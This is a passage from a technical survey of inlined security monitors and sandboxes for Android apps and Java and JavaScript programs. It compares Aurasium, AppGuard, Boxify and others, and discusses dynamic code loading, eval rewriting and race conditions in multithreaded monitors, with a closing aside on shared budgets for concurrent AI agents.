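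Xu and colleagues proposed running untrusted native code under a tool that translates its machine instructions as it runs and adds limits on memory writes, system calls and jumps into the C library. They did not have time to build it. Its limits closely resemble the guards in Erlingsson and Schneider's x86 rewriter, which made a memory-intensive program much slower.

#### The price of checking low down

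A check in the C library gets less information than one on a Java method. When an app sends a text message, its Java code calls `sendTextMessage` with a phone number and the text, and a guard on that method could read both directly. The app can't send the message itself, so Android's Java library packs the request into a string of bytes and sends it to a system service through Binder, Android's mechanism for communication between processes. In the C library, the request becomes a call to `ioctl`, a general-purpose function that also carries requests for contacts, location and almost everything else the services provide.

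To tell whether an app is texting a premium-rate number, Aurasium has to work out which service the bytes are for and which operation they request, then unpack the arguments in the right order. The layout of these bytes is internal to Android, so its developers can change it in any release. Xu and colleagues found it largely unchanged across versions 2.2, 2.3 and 3.x, so their code worked on all of them. Backes and colleagues saw the reliance on this layout as a weakness of the approach, since the next version might break it.

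Returning a false answer is also harder from the C library. A guard on a Java method can return any suitable object, but a monitor in the C library has to produce something that the layers above it will accept. Aurasium does this for contacts by wrapping the object that the app receives. Some operations also never reach the C library's guarded functions. Backes and colleagues give the example of a policy that replaces MD5, an old and insecure method of computing fingerprints of data, with a stronger one. AppGuard can enforce this policy by redirecting a Java method, but Aurasium can't, because the computation happens entirely inside the app.

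#### Dr. Android and Mr. Hide: taking the permissions away

*Dr. Android and Mr. Hide* (Jeon, Micinski and colleagues, 2011) uses the checks that Android already performs outside the app. Its rewriter, Dr. Android, deletes a broad permission, such as full Internet access, from the app's manifest. Dr. Android then replaces the app's calls to the corresponding Java methods with calls to Mr. Hide, a separate app that has the broad permission. Mr. Hide checks each request against a narrower permission, such as access to a single web domain, and carries out the requests that pass.

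Native code in the rewritten app can skip the replacement calls, but this gives it no extra access. The kernel refuses it a network connection, for example, because the app no longer has the Internet permission. Reflective calls and any calls that the rewriter missed are limited in the same way. A mistake by the rewriter therefore tends to break a feature of the app, whereas in AppGuard or Aurasium it would leave a way around the policy.

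Davis and colleagues had considered this design for I-ARM-Droid and rejected it for three reasons. Forwarding a call is complicated when its arguments refer to something inside the app, such as an open database connection. Calls between apps are slow. The monitor also has to hold the permissions of every app it serves, so a bug in it could give an app permissions it never had. Backes and colleagues add that the monitor may not be ready when an app makes its first request. Jeon and colleagues addressed this by showing a splash screen while the app connects to Mr. Hide, but other apps can start some parts of an app without going through that screen.

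The work also involves reproducing much of Android's library. Jeon and colleagues examined 19 popular free apps, which together used seven sensitive permissions 66 times. Dr. Android and Mr. Hide could fully replace 40 of these uses and partly replace another 8. Some apps lost embedded web pages, certain encrypted connections or more elaborate ads, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to the prototype, not the design. They concede that an app could leak a little information through its permitted ad requests, for example by varying their timing.

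#### Comparing the four

Backes and colleagues compared the systems, using the overhead that each team had measured for itself:

| System | Monitor's location | Handles native code | Handles reflection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurasium | Inside the app | Partly | Yes | 14–35% |
| Dr. Android and Mr. Hide | Separate app | Partly | Partly | 10–50% |
| I-ARM-Droid | Inside the app | No | Partly | 16% |
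| AppGuard | Inside the app | Partly | Yes | 1–21% |

The three "partly" entries for native code mean different things. AppGuard catches native code that calls a guarded Java method, and Aurasium catches native code that uses the C library normally, so both work only if the native code doesn't try to avoid them. Mr. Hide gives native code no way to make its requests, so any native library that needs the network stops working, whether it is legitimate or hostile.

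The overheads can't be compared directly because each team timed different operations. I-ARM-Droid's 16 percent comes from its text-building test, in which each call took only a tiny amount longer. Mr. Hide's 50 percent comes from a test of 100 contact queries, which took 0.95 seconds instead of 0.63. Some of the percentages also don't match the measured times. Opening a network socket under AppGuard took 0.0212 milliseconds instead of 0.0186, an increase of 14 percent, not the 21.4 percent the table reports. Aurasium lists 14 percent for contact queries, but its times of 1,270 and 1,340 milliseconds give about 6 percent. None of the four systems was likely to make an ordinary app feel slow, since apps spend most of their time doing other things.

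Hao, Singh and Du evaluated Android bytecode rewriters in 2013 and found several general ways for apps to get around checks on Java methods. They also recommended ways to build rewriters that leave fewer such gaps.

### How common native code was, and what it did

Refusing native code, or running it without permissions, is attractive only if few apps depend on it. Backes and colleagues found native libraries in 3,905 of 25,482 apps, or 15 percent. Many of these apps were games, and the share among other apps was 9 percent.

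Afonso and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1,208,476 free apps, downloaded from Google Play between May 2012 and August 2014. They first searched each app for signs of native code and found some in 446,562, or 37 percent. This measure is broader than the one Backes and colleagues used, because it includes apps that merely contain a call to start another program. About 18 percent of the apps contained a native program or library file, which is close to the earlier figure.

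Afonso and colleagues then ran each of the 446,562 apps for two minutes in an emulator (a simulated phone), feeding it random input and recording what its native code did. Only 149,949 apps ran any native code. They examined 20 of the others and found no way to reach the native code in any of them. Often a developer had included a third-party library and used only part of it.

NativeGuard, an earlier sandbox, moves an app's native code into a separate process that has no permissions by default. Its designers assumed that legitimate native code rarely needs any. In their recordings, Afonso and colleagues found 3,669 apps whose native code did something that required a permission, most often using the network or reading and writing the phone's shared storage. If the sandbox granted only network and storage permissions, only 152 of these apps would still fail.

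Afonso and colleagues also generated a more detailed policy from the recordings. They grouped similar system calls, for example by treating all files in an app's own folder alike, and added the most common calls to a list until it covered everything that 99 percent of the apps running native code had done. They built a second list the same way for the Java methods that native code calls. Together the two lists would block at least one recorded action in 2,730 apps, 51 of which had more than a million installations each. The researchers report this as 0.23 percent of their sample, but most apps in the sample never ran native code. It is 1.8 percent of the 149,949 that did.

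The true number is probably higher, because two minutes of random input exercises little of an app. In a smaller test on 177 apps, the emulator reached on average only 7 percent of the functions in their native libraries. Anyone enforcing these lists would first have to run them in a reporting mode, as Afonso and colleagues suggest, to find the legitimate actions that the recordings missed.

In exchange, the policy would block 10 of 13 known attacks that use native code to take full control of a phone. The other three rely on system calls that ordinary apps also make. The policy would do much less to enforce a rule such as the file-then-send one. Because it is based on what native code normally does, it has to allow the network connections that many legitimate libraries open, whatever the app has read beforehand.

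Afonso and colleagues also looked through the apps that the policy would block and found seven that used native code to modify their own Java code. All seven used the same library, from a service that makes apps harder to reverse-engineer. The practice was already in use on Google Play, though the count doesn't show how common it was because it covers only the blocked apps.

### Boxify: an app with no permissions of its own

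Backes, Bugiel and colleagues (2015), in *Boxify*, set four requirements for a way to confine apps:

1. It works on an ordinary phone, without changes to Android.
2. It doesn't modify the app.
3. A strong boundary separates the monitor from the untrusted code, and the app can't avoid the monitor by using a kind of code that it doesn't watch.
4. The monitor covers every interaction between the app and the system, or else the interactions that it doesn't cover fail by default.

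AppGuard, Aurasium and I-ARM-Droid meet only the first. Changes to Android itself can meet the third and fourth, but few users will install a modified version of Android. Dr. Android and Mr. Hide also meets the third, because its monitor runs in another process. Backes and colleagues argue that it does not meet the fourth, because a rewritten app loses its Android permissions but can still use files and contact system services. Other researchers had shown that apps with no permissions could still violate users' privacy.

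Boxify relies on isolated processes, which Android introduced in version 4.1 and Chrome uses to run the code that displays web pages. An isolated process gets a random user ID and no permissions. It can't open network connections, read the private files of the app that started it, or contact other apps, and it can use only a few essential system services. Most apps would fail immediately with these restrictions, so Boxify has to give each app back the abilities it needs, one request at a time.

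#### How a request gets through

Boxify is an ordinary app, and the user installs other apps inside it. To run one, Boxify starts an isolated process that contains a small amount of Boxify's code. It then sends that process the instruction that Android normally sends to a new process to load an app. Android treats the untrusted app as part of Boxify rather than as a separate app.

Boxify's main process, called the Broker, has the permissions and contains the monitor. Code in the isolated process redirects the app's requests to it. For system services, Boxify replaces the app's connection to the directory where apps look up services, so the Broker answers every lookup and can put itself in the middle of what follows. For files and network connections, it replaces addresses in the C library's tables, as Aurasium does. The file-then-send rule could work like this:

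```
  isolated process                        Broker

  open private file   --- request --->    privateRead = true
                      <-- open file --    open the file

  connect to server   --- request --->    if privateRead: refuse

otherwise connect
```

The app's native code can undo the redirection, as it could in Aurasium, but it still can't open a network connection by calling the kernel directly, because the kernel denies network access to isolated processes. Nor can it reset `privateRead`, which is in the memory of another process with another user ID. The kernel enforces the security boundary, and Backes and colleagues describe the redirecting code as a compatibility layer rather than part of that boundary, since it only keeps apps working.

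Unlike an inlined monitor, Boxify doesn't have to process the app's code, recognise sensitive calls in it or keep the app from changing its own memory. It still has to make correct decisions about the requests that reach the Broker.

Boxify also has trouble enforcing a rule against sending data after reading a private file. It lets most operations on files and connections that are already open run without the Broker. Redirecting them to the Broker wouldn't help, because an isolated process is allowed to perform them directly and the app could remove the redirection. An app that connects to a server before reading the private file can therefore send the contents over the open connection without going through the Broker. To prevent this, the policy would have to refuse access to private files while the app has a connection open, which is stricter than the original rule. AppGuard could in principle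 check each send, but only if the app's native code hadn't tampered with its checks.

#### Rebuilding the requests

The Broker receives requests to system services as raw bytes, so it must decode them, as Aurasium does. Backes and colleagues automated most of this decoding. Android's developers describe each service's interface in a definition file, from which their tools generate the code that packs and unpacks requests. The unpacking code is already on every phone, so the Broker uses it to turn the bytes back into Java objects.

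The interfaces still change between Android versions. Boxify therefore stores each request's arguments by name in a form that is the same for every version, and the policy code works only with that form. Backes and colleagues automatically generated 4,242 of the prototype's 11,901 lines of Java for this purpose. The prototype ran on every Android version from 4.1 to 5.1, which together covered about nine in ten devices at the time.

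A check in the Broker can therefore read a phone number or the name of a contact list almost as clearly as a check on a Java method can. Backes and colleagues added a feature that gives apps false or filtered personal data, in 351 lines of code. But the Broker can check only what leaves the app's process. AppGuard's rule about passphrases has no equivalent in Boxify, because the encryption app creates its keys without calling anything outside its own process.

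#### Cost and remaining risks

Most of Boxify's overhead comes from sending requests between processes. On a Nexus 5 phone, each redirected file operation took about 110 microseconds longer. Opening a file, for example, took 123 microseconds instead of 9.5, but reading and writing the open file ran at full speed. Opening the camera took 1.2 percent longer and querying contacts 12 percent longer. Scores on four general benchmark apps fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percent, which is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

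Compatibility was a bigger problem. Backes and colleagues ran 1,079 popular apps in Boxify with 500 random inputs each, and 93 (8.6 percent) crashed, mostly because they used unusual system calls or Android functions that the Broker didn't yet support. In a similar test, AppGuard made fewer than 1 percent of previously stable apps crash. The comparison favors AppGuard, because when a rewriting tool fails to cover a function, the call goes through unchecked and the app keeps working, while the same omission in Boxify causes an error that someone can find and fix.

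Boxify depends on the Linux kernel far more than a pure Java monitor does. An isolated process can still make system calls, so an app could exploit a kernel flaw to take over the phone. Backes and colleagues assumed that the kernel was sound, and expected later Android versions to let apps block system calls that a process doesn't need. An app could also attack the Broker, which usually holds every available permission because it can't know in advance which apps the user will install. This was one of the objections that Davis and colleagues had raised to a monitor in a separate app. Android didn't let an app drop a permission while running, so an app that exploited a flaw in the Broker could gain access to all of the Broker's permissions.

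## Code that arrives after rewriting: dynamic loading and on-the-fly inlining

Boxify confines all code that runs in its isolated process, regardless of when the code arrived. An inlined monitor's rewriter processes a program's code only once, before the program starts, but many programs obtain more code later. They download a bytecode file, decrypt one from their own package, or build a string of source code and evaluate it. This dynamically loaded code contains no checks because the rewriter never processed it.

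The file-then-send program could load code like this:

```
+ if isPrivate(file): privateRead = true
  text = read(file)
  show(text)
  c = loadClass(codeFile)
  run(c, report)
```

Suppose the class in `codeFile` contains an ordinary call to `send`. Unlike a reflective call, this one names its target explicitly, and the rewriter would have guarded it if the class had been in the program from the start. Because the class is loaded after rewriting, the call has no call-site check. A callee-site check still works, because the new code runs the same `send` method as the old code.

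The monitor's record, `privateRead`, is also exposed to classes loaded after rewriting. Choosing an unused name and scanning for writes protect the field only from the original program. Anyone can read the name in the rewritten program and write a class that uses it. If the inserted checks are spread over several classes, the field must be accessible to all of them, and so to the new class too.

### How and why Android apps load code

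Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues, in *Execute This! Analyzing Unsafe and Malicious Dynamic Code Loading in Android Applications*, describe five methods:

- An app can create a class loader, a Java object that turns a file of bytecode into classes. Android's class loaders accept files from any location, including files that the app has just downloaded.
- An app can open the package of another installed app and load the code inside.
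- An app can load native libraries.
- An app can start another program on the phone, such as the command shell.
- An app can ask Android to install a complete new app, which the user has to approve.

The first two bring new bytecode into the app's own process, where an inlined monitor would need to check it.

Honest developers had good reasons to load additional code at run time. In April 2013, Facebook sent test versions of its app directly to selected users, because Google Play did not yet let developers release an update to only some of them. Some apps shared a framework that the user installed once as a separate app, which saved space. Advertising libraries downloaded their own updates so that these could reach users before every app's developer released a new version. Other apps loaded add-ons, such as themes for a messaging app or extra levels for a game, most of which contained code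 as well as data.

Poeplau and colleagues also showed that a check before installation can't cover code that an app downloads later. They submitted an app to Google Play that did nothing except download and run whatever code their server supplied. Google accepted it in about 90 minutes, and the server's log showed no request for the code during the review. The server supplied only harmless code, and only to the researchers' own phones. In *DYDROID*, Qu, Alam and colleagues report a later test in which Google Play rejected a malicious app but then approved an app like Poeplau's that could load it. In April 2013, Google had forbidden apps from updating their own code outside the store, but Android had no way to enforce the rule.

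### How common loading was

Three studies measured the practice between 2012 and 2016. Seo, Kim and colleagues, in *FLEXDROID*, counted third-party libraries, while the other two counted apps.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poeplau and colleagues | 1,632 apps with over a million installations, May 2012 | Contain code that loads classes through a class loader | 83 (5%) |
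| Poeplau and colleagues | 50 most popular free apps, August 2013 | Same | 17 (34%) |
| Seo and colleagues | 295 libraries found in 100,000 apps, published 2016 | Use class loading | 27.9% |
| Qu and colleagues | 58,739 apps, November 2016 | Contain code that creates a class loader | 40,849 (70%) |
| Qu and colleagues | Same | Loaded bytecode during a test run | 16,768 (29%) |

Two larger figures from these studies are easy to misread. Poeplau and colleagues found code for at least one of the five methods in 32 percent of their 1,632 apps, but in most of those apps the only such code was for starting another program, and some of it came from general Java frameworks that use it on other systems. Seo and colleagues report that 72 percent of the libraries rely on "dynamic code execution", a term they also use for reflection and threads.

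The gap between 70 and 29 percent in the last two rows has two causes. Some apps contain loading code that they never use, and the test missed some loads because it fed each app random input. *Detecting Vulnerable Android Inter-App Communication in Dynamically Loaded Code*, by Alhanahnah, Yan and colleagues, criticises this kind of test for missing loads. The true share of apps that loaded bytecode probably lies between the two figures.

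The loading was for advertising in 15,012 of the 16,768 apps. In all but 13 apps, a third-party library started at least some of the loading, so the app's developer may not have known what would run. Only 27 apps fetched their code from a remote server, each through an advertising library from the Chinese company Baidu. Most of the other code must have been in the app's package already, so a rewriter could have reached much of it by opening every file in the package, as long as the files were not encrypted.

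Encryption was rare in that sample. Qu and colleagues found 140 apps that kept all their bytecode encrypted and decrypted it at launch, usually to prevent copying. Encryption is much more common in some markets today. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* (2025) examined about 7,900 Chinese apps and found that a third used the basic version of a packer from the company 360. Packers encrypt an app's code and decrypt it in several stages as the app runs.

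Android has also become stricter since the three studies. According to the security company Bitdefender, an app that targets Android 14 must mark any code file read-only before loading it, or the system raises an error. This protects a benign app from an attacker who alters the file, but it doesn't restrict which code the app can load. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, lets users stop an app loading code from storage. It added this switch in August 2024 without a global setting because many apps still depended on such loading through Google Play, according to ILIKETRAINS in *DLC via storage* on the project's forum.

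### Approving code before it loads

Erlingsson and Schneider ruled out programs that load classes while running. A rewriter that followed this rule in 2016 would have rejected 70 percent of the apps in Qu and colleagues' sample, because it can detect that an app contains code for dynamic loading but can't determine whether the app will use it.

Poeplau and colleagues proposed a check in the operating system instead, and built it into Android 4.3. The user chooses one or more verification services, each of which publishes a signed list of fingerprints of the code files it has approved. When an app tries to load a file, the virtual machine computes the file's fingerprint and loads the file only if the fingerprint is on one of these lists.

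They placed the check in the virtual machine's native code. If it had been in Android's Java library, an app could have bypassed it by using reflection to call the private method that does the actual loading. Android also stores an optimised copy of each file it loads, and the app may choose where, so an attacker could wait for the original to pass the check and then overwrite the copy. To prevent this, they suggest that Android also record the copy's fingerprint and check it on later loads.

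The overhead was small. On a desktop processor, computing the fingerprint of a 20-megabyte file took 123 milliseconds, and searching a list of a million entries took 0.25 milliseconds. The list occupied about 30 megabytes of memory. The prototype blocked every loading method in the test app, although with new apps it blocked the launch rather than the installation.

This check decides which code may run, but it doesn't add a policy to that code. It would serve an inlined monitor if the verification service approved only files that the rewriter had produced. That could work for code that exists in advance, such as a shared framework or a game's extra levels, but not for code that the program creates as it runs. The check also requires a modified version of Android, and the verification service must establish that any native library it approves won't bring in further code. Apple's iOS avoided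 that last problem by requiring a signature on every page of executable memory, which left Apple as the only judge of what could run. Poeplau and colleagues thought this approach would require too many changes to Android phones.

### Rewriting each class as it loads

Another approach is to run the rewriter as part of loading. The Java virtual machine loads a class only when the program first needs it. A class loader finds the class's bytes and passes them to the virtual machine, which turns them into a class. A rewriter that runs between these steps can process a downloaded or decrypted class just as it would one that came with the program.

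The call-site rewriter in Mullan and Buckley's appendix works this way. It is a Java agent, a program that can change another program's code as that program runs. The virtual machine starts the agent before the application, then passes it the bytes of each class that loads. The agent returns an edited version, or nothing if the class needs no change. It skips classes from the two loaders that supply Java's own platform, so whether a class counts as trusted depends on which loader it came from.

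This enforces a policy only if the program has no other way to turn bytes into a class. Java programs can create class loaders, so if the rewriter is a class loader, the program could create a second one and load the unchecked file through that. The rewriter therefore has to guard both the creation of class loaders and the routine that defines a class, including when the program reaches them by reflection. Rewriting is easier with a Java agent, which also receives classes from the program's own loaders. But agents can redefine classes that have already loaded, so the program must not be able to start its own agent and remove the checks.

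The new code also has to share the old code's monitor state. Java identifies a class by its name together with its loader, so two loaders can each create a class named `Monitor`, with separate copies of `privateRead`. If a newly loaded class used the second copy, the flag it checked would still be false after the program had read a private file. All the loaders therefore have to get `Monitor` from one shared loader. The rewriter must also reject any incoming class that already refers to `privateRead`.

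Another danger is that if a Java agent fails while editing a class, Java loads the original version. That is reasonable for a tool that measures performance, but a security rewriter has to catch its own errors and return something the virtual machine will refuse to load.

A load-time rewriter is part of the running system and has to parse files that an attacker may have designed to confuse it. It is also hard to build. When Java's maintainers suggested replacing the Security Manager with Java agents, Mathieu (2024) objected in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24* that many projects couldn't manage such low-level work, that later Java releases might break their agents, and that dozens of slightly different agents could create security holes.

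Poeplau and colleagues thought running a rewriter on an Android phone would take too much computing power and battery, though they did not measure this. The loading itself is easy to find. Qu and colleagues report that all bytecode loads went through two types of class loader, which let them intercept every load on a modified phone. Some advertising libraries deleted their code files immediately after loading them, so the system made those deletions fail silently to keep the files for analysis.

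### Rewriting strings as the program evaluates them

JavaScript, Python and several other languages have an instruction, usually called `eval`, that runs a string as code. The string may come from a server, or the program may assemble it just before running it, so there is no file to approve or class to intercept. *On-the-fly Inlining of Dynamic Security Monitors* (Magazinius, Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) solves this by including the rewriter in the rewritten program. If `trans` is the function that inserts checks into source text, the rewriter replaces every `eval(s)` with `eval(trans(s))`. If the string also contains an `eval`, `trans` replaces it in the same way, so the method works for `eval` calls nested to any depth.

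For the file-then-send rule, `trans` would only need to add the usual lines around reads and sends. Magazinius and colleagues enforced a stricter kind of policy, which controls where information flows. Each variable x is either public (L) or secret (H), and the monitor stores its current level in an extra variable x′. Another variable, `pc`, is H whenever the program's choice of which instructions to run has depended on a secret. In the rules below, ⊔ takes the higher of two levels, and pc ⊑ x′ means that `pc` is no higher than x′:

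```
x := e     becomes   if pc ⊑ x′ then x′ := level(e) ⊔ pc; x := e
                     else loop forever

eval(e)    becomes   saved := pc; pc := pc ⊔ level(e)
                     eval(trans(e))
                     pc := saved
```

The first rule prevents a program from changing a public variable while it is acting on a secret. The second raises `pc` when the string depends on a secret, because the choice of code then reveals something about that secret. The level of an expression has to come from the variables in it, not from its value, which may look harmless. If a secret variable contains the word "text", only the variable's name shows that the resulting string is secret.

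Now take a program in which `h` is secret and `l` is public:

```
h = true
l = false
if h: eval("l = true")
```

The program never copies `h` into `l`, but `l` ends up with the same value. After rewriting, it becomes:

```
  h = true
  l = false
+ saved = pc
+ pc = pc ⊔ h′
  if h: eval(trans("l = true"))
+ pc = saved
```

Only one of the original lines has changed, to include `trans`. When the program reaches it, `pc` is H because the condition depends on `h`. The function `trans` receives the string and returns this:

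```
+ if pc is H and l′ is L: halt()
+ l′ = pc
  l = true
```

The program never reaches the assignment, because the formal version loops forever and the JavaScript version raises an error. The monitor would also block the assignment if both branches of the condition set `l` to true, even though this would reveal nothing. In return, the monitor never has to analyse the branches that the program doesn't take, which makes the method suitable for strings that nobody has seen before.

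#### What the proof covers

Magazinius and colleagues proved that rewritten programs satisfy a property called termination-insensitive noninterference. Let Γ be the initial assignment of levels to variables. Write m₁ =_Γ m₂ if two memories agree on every variable that Γ marks L. The theorem then states that for any two runs of the rewritten program that both finish, starting from m₁ and m₂ and ending in m₁′ and m₂′:

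```
m₁ =_Γ m₂   implies   m₁′ =_Γ′ m₂′
```

Here Γ′ is the monitor's final assignment of levels. In other words, changing the secrets can't change the public results. The central step in the proof is to show that while `pc` is H, no public variable changes its value or level, whatever code the program evaluates.

The theorem doesn't cover runs that fail to finish. In the example, an observer who sees that the program has stopped can infer that `h` was true. The proof is for a small language without objects or exceptions, and it assumes that the monitor's variable names never occur in the program or in any string the program evaluates.

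That last assumption can fail in real JavaScript. A program can build the name `pc` as a string and use it to reach the variable, or replace `trans` with a function that returns its input unchanged. Magazinius and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing tools that limit programs to a safe subset of JavaScript.

*Inlined Information Flow Monitoring for JavaScript* (Chudnov and Naumann, 2015) protects the monitor more directly. Its rewriter handles nearly all of the JavaScript standard of the time. It starts the name of each monitor variable with a random prefix and routes every operation in the program through the monitor, so only evaluated text could refer to those variables. It then rejects any evaluated text that mentions them, so an attacker would gain nothing by guessing the prefix. Because the rewriter is written in Haskell, which doesn't run in the browser, each string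 has to go to a separate proxy server for rewriting before the page can evaluate it.

#### What it costs

Magazinius and colleagues translated a few tiny programs by hand and timed them in Firefox. They reported running times two to three times the original, but only about 1.3 to 1.6 times for programs that use `eval`, probably because `eval` was already slow. A million rounds of one such program took 18.7 seconds instead of 13.7. The slowdown could be greater for a large program with long strings, since `trans` has to parse each string in full. Chudnov and Naumann cite a much wider range of slowdowns for this group's hand-translated programs, from 20 to 1,700 percent depending on the browser. Magazinius and colleagues added tests of automatic rewriting in a 2012 journal version.

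Chudnov and Naumann's monitor made most of their benchmark programs 101 to 364 times slower, although one that reads stored data took only about eight times as long. Much of the slowdown comes from the policy, because tracking information requires the monitor to act on every addition and assignment, while a rule about files and networks needs checks only at a few calls. Chudnov and Naumann consider the tool practical for testing and auditing, but not yet for general browsing. It stopped the attacks in all four of their sample web applications, which included a payment page and an advertisement that tried to read private data.

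### Where the repairs stop

Both kinds of rewriter need code in a form they can parse, so neither can process a native library. A rewriter can handle an encrypted class if the program decrypts it before passing it to a class loader, but packers often decrypt with native code, which can also place the result in memory without going through the loader. Chudnov and Naumann's rewriter doesn't accept JavaScript's old `with` statement or extensions that only some browsers support.

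A program might also contain an interpreter for a small language and download scripts in that language. Poeplau and colleagues list this as a limitation of their check, because the virtual machine treats the scripts as data and never loads them as code. Two other researchers had used a similar method to get past Google's review in 2012. An inlined monitor works better here, because a script can send data only if the interpreter calls `send`, and the rewriter has already put a check at that call. A script can avoid the check only if the interpreter can call methods by reflection and the rewriter hasn't guarded reflective calls.

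A rewriter also has no control over code that loads outside the program. If an app starts the command shell or gets the user to install a second app, the new process has none of the monitor's checks and no access to `privateRead`. Poeplau and colleagues couldn't solve this with their lists of approved code either, because a shell is a legitimate part of every Android phone and can do almost anything. They proposed requiring a separate permission for an app to start other programs, which the user would see before installing the app.

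## Threads that share the monitor's state: the inliner for multithreaded Java

A shell or a second app runs in a separate process that can't access the monitor's record. Threads inside one program cause the opposite problem, because they all share the record. Even if the rewriter has processed all the code, whether a check passes can depend on which thread runs first, which is called a race.

Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2010), in *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs*, use a chess game for mobile phones as an example. Two players can send each other moves as text messages, one message per move, and the game allows each player at most 100 moves. A policy can therefore limit the game to 100 messages. They write this policy in ConSpec, a language whose rules run before or after a listed method. One rule checks the number of messages before each send, and another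 adds one to it after the send returns. Their check as printed allows a send when the count is already 100, so it would let 101 messages through even with one thread. With that corrected, a rewriter would add these lines:

```
+ if count >= 100: halt()
  send(message)
+ count = count + 1
```

Now suppose the count is 99 and two threads each want to send a message:

```
  thread 1                    thread 2                    count

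99
  check: 99 < 100, pass                                      99
                              check: 99 < 100, pass          99
  send message 100                                           99
                              send message 101               99
  count = count + 1                                         100
                              count = count + 1             101
```

Both checks pass because the count doesn't change until a send returns. With ten threads instead of two, the game could send 109 messages.

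Programmers usually prevent races with a lock, which lets only one thread at a time run the code it protects. A lock around each line that uses `count` is necessary, because otherwise both threads could read 99 and both write 100, and the count would miss a message. But it isn't enough, because the threads in the timeline above already take turns using the count, and the extra message still goes out.

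The monitor can close the gap in two ways. It can hold the lock from the check until after the update, including during the send, or it can add one to the count before the send, in the same locked step as the check. The same four researchers studied both designs in three papers between 2009 and 2014, and worked out which policies inserted code can enforce exactly.

### What a correct inliner has to do

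Dam and colleagues describe a program by its calls to the platform's library. An action is a call into the library or a return from it, whether normal or with an error, and each action carries the name of the thread that performed it. A trace is the sequence of actions that a run has produced so far. Let T(P) be the set of all traces that program P can produce, Π the set of traces that the policy allows, and I(Π, P) the program that the inliner produces from P. They then define three properties:

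```
security          T(I(Π, P)) ⊆ Π
conservativity    T(I(Π, P)) ⊆ T(P)
transparency      T(P) ∩ Π ⊆ T(I(Π, P))
```

Security means that the rewritten program never breaks the policy. Conservativity means that rewriting adds no new behaviour. Transparency means that rewriting removes no behaviour that the policy allows.

Two of the three properties are easy to achieve together. A tool that replaced every program with one that does nothing would be secure and conservative, and a tool that returned every program unchanged would be conservative and transparent. A tool with all three properties satisfies T(I(Π, P)) = T(P) ∩ Π, so the rewritten program can do exactly what the original could do within the policy.

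### A policy that inserted code cannot enforce exactly

Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Security Monitor Inlining for Multithreaded Java*, proved that no inliner for multithreaded Java can be both secure and transparent for every policy. One policy is enough to show this: a program may call the library method n only after it has called the library method m. Take a program with two threads:

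```
thread 1:  m()          thread 2:  n()
```

Write m↑ for the call to m and m↓ for its return. If both calls start before either returns, the trace can begin in two ways:

```
m↑ n↑      allowed
n↑ m↑      forbidden
```

Suppose an inliner is transparent. The policy allows the trace m↑ n↑, so the rewritten program must be able to produce it. In that run, thread 2 calls n while thread 1 is still inside m. Thread 1 is executing the library's code between m↑ and n↑, so its inserted code last ran before the call to m. Thread 2 therefore can't determine from the program's memory whether thread 1 has called m or is only about to.

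If thread 1 instead pauses just before it calls m, thread 2 finds the same memory as before, so it still calls n. The trace then starts with n↑, which the policy forbids, so the inliner is not secure.

Any inliner has to record the call to m either before or after the call. If it records the call beforehand, thread 2 may call n before m has started. If it records the call afterward, it stops thread 2 from calling n while m is running, even though the policy allows that. The proof assumes that library methods don't change the program's variables, since thread 2 could otherwise learn from such a change that m had started.

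The difficulty disappears if the policy changes slightly, so that the program may call n only after m has *returned*. Thread 1 can then run inserted code after the return, and thread 2 can check the result before it calls n.

### Race-free policies

Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2014), in *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java*, generalised this to identify exactly which policies an inliner can enforce. The answer depends on which orderings a program can impose on its own actions. Suppose one thread performs an action and another thread performs a later one:

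| Earlier action, thread 1 | Later action, thread 2 | Can the program guarantee this order? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Call | Yes. Thread 1 signals after the return, and thread 2 waits for the signal before calling. |
| Call | Call | No. Thread 1 can't signal from inside the library. |
| Call | Return | No. Thread 1 can't signal, and the library decides when thread 2's call returns. |
| Return | Return | No. The library decides when each call returns. |

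Let T = α₁ … αₙ be a trace. A reordering T′ of T is a *client-order preserving permutation* if αᵢ still comes before αⱼ whenever i < j and one of these holds:

- the same thread performed both actions, or
- αᵢ is a return and αⱼ is a call.

The "client" is the program, as opposed to the library it calls. A policy Π is *race-free* if, for every trace T in Π, every client-order preserving permutation of T is also in Π. So whether a race-free policy allows a trace never depends on an ordering that the program can't control.

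The general theorem is that no inliner can be both secure and transparent for a policy that is not race-free. The proof relies on the fact that a program that can produce T can also produce every client-order preserving permutation of T. You can turn T into any such permutation T′ by repeatedly swapping neighbouring actions from different threads, without ever swapping a return with a call that follows it. The program can't prevent these swaps. If the earlier action is a call, its thread might have paused just before making it. If both actions are returns, the library might have finished the other call first.

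If Π is not race-free, there is a trace T in Π with a client-order preserving permutation T′ outside Π. A program with one thread for each thread in T, each making the same calls in the same order, can produce T. A transparent inliner has to keep T possible. By the fact above, the rewritten program can then also produce T′, which breaks the policy, so the inliner isn't secure.

#### The message limit again

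Suppose the game has sent 99 messages and the policy adds to the count when a send returns. Let s₁ and s₂ be sends by two threads:

```
T  =  s₁↑  s₂↑  s₁↓  s₂↓      count is 99 at both calls: allowed
T′ =  s₁↑  s₁↓  s₂↑  s₂↓      count is 100 at s₂↑: forbidden
```

T′ differs from T only in that the return of s₁ comes before the call to s₂ instead of after it. The program can't guarantee the order in T, so T′ is a client-order preserving permutation of T, and the policy is not race-free.

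T also contains the 101st message. The policy as written permits 101 messages whenever two sends overlap, so enforcing it perfectly would still allow more messages than the phone's owner wanted.

If the policy increments the count when `send` is called, it allows at most 100 calls. Reordering a trace doesn't change the number of calls in it, so this version is race-free. But a failed send uses up part of the allowance, so a player with poor reception might not be able to finish a game.

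The policy can fix that by subtracting one when a send fails with an error. It remains race-free, because if a failure comes before a new call in one trace, it comes before that call in every client-order preserving permutation, so it still makes room for the call. But this is safe only if an error always means that no message left the phone.

Software for AI agents has the same problem when several agents spend from one budget at the same time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls an approval a "stale authorization" if it is based on a record that another operation has since changed. *Token Budgets* (2026) includes tests of a budget shared by three concurrent agents. Each agent reserves an amount under a lock before calling the language model and gets a refund after the call returns.

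### Holding the lock during the call

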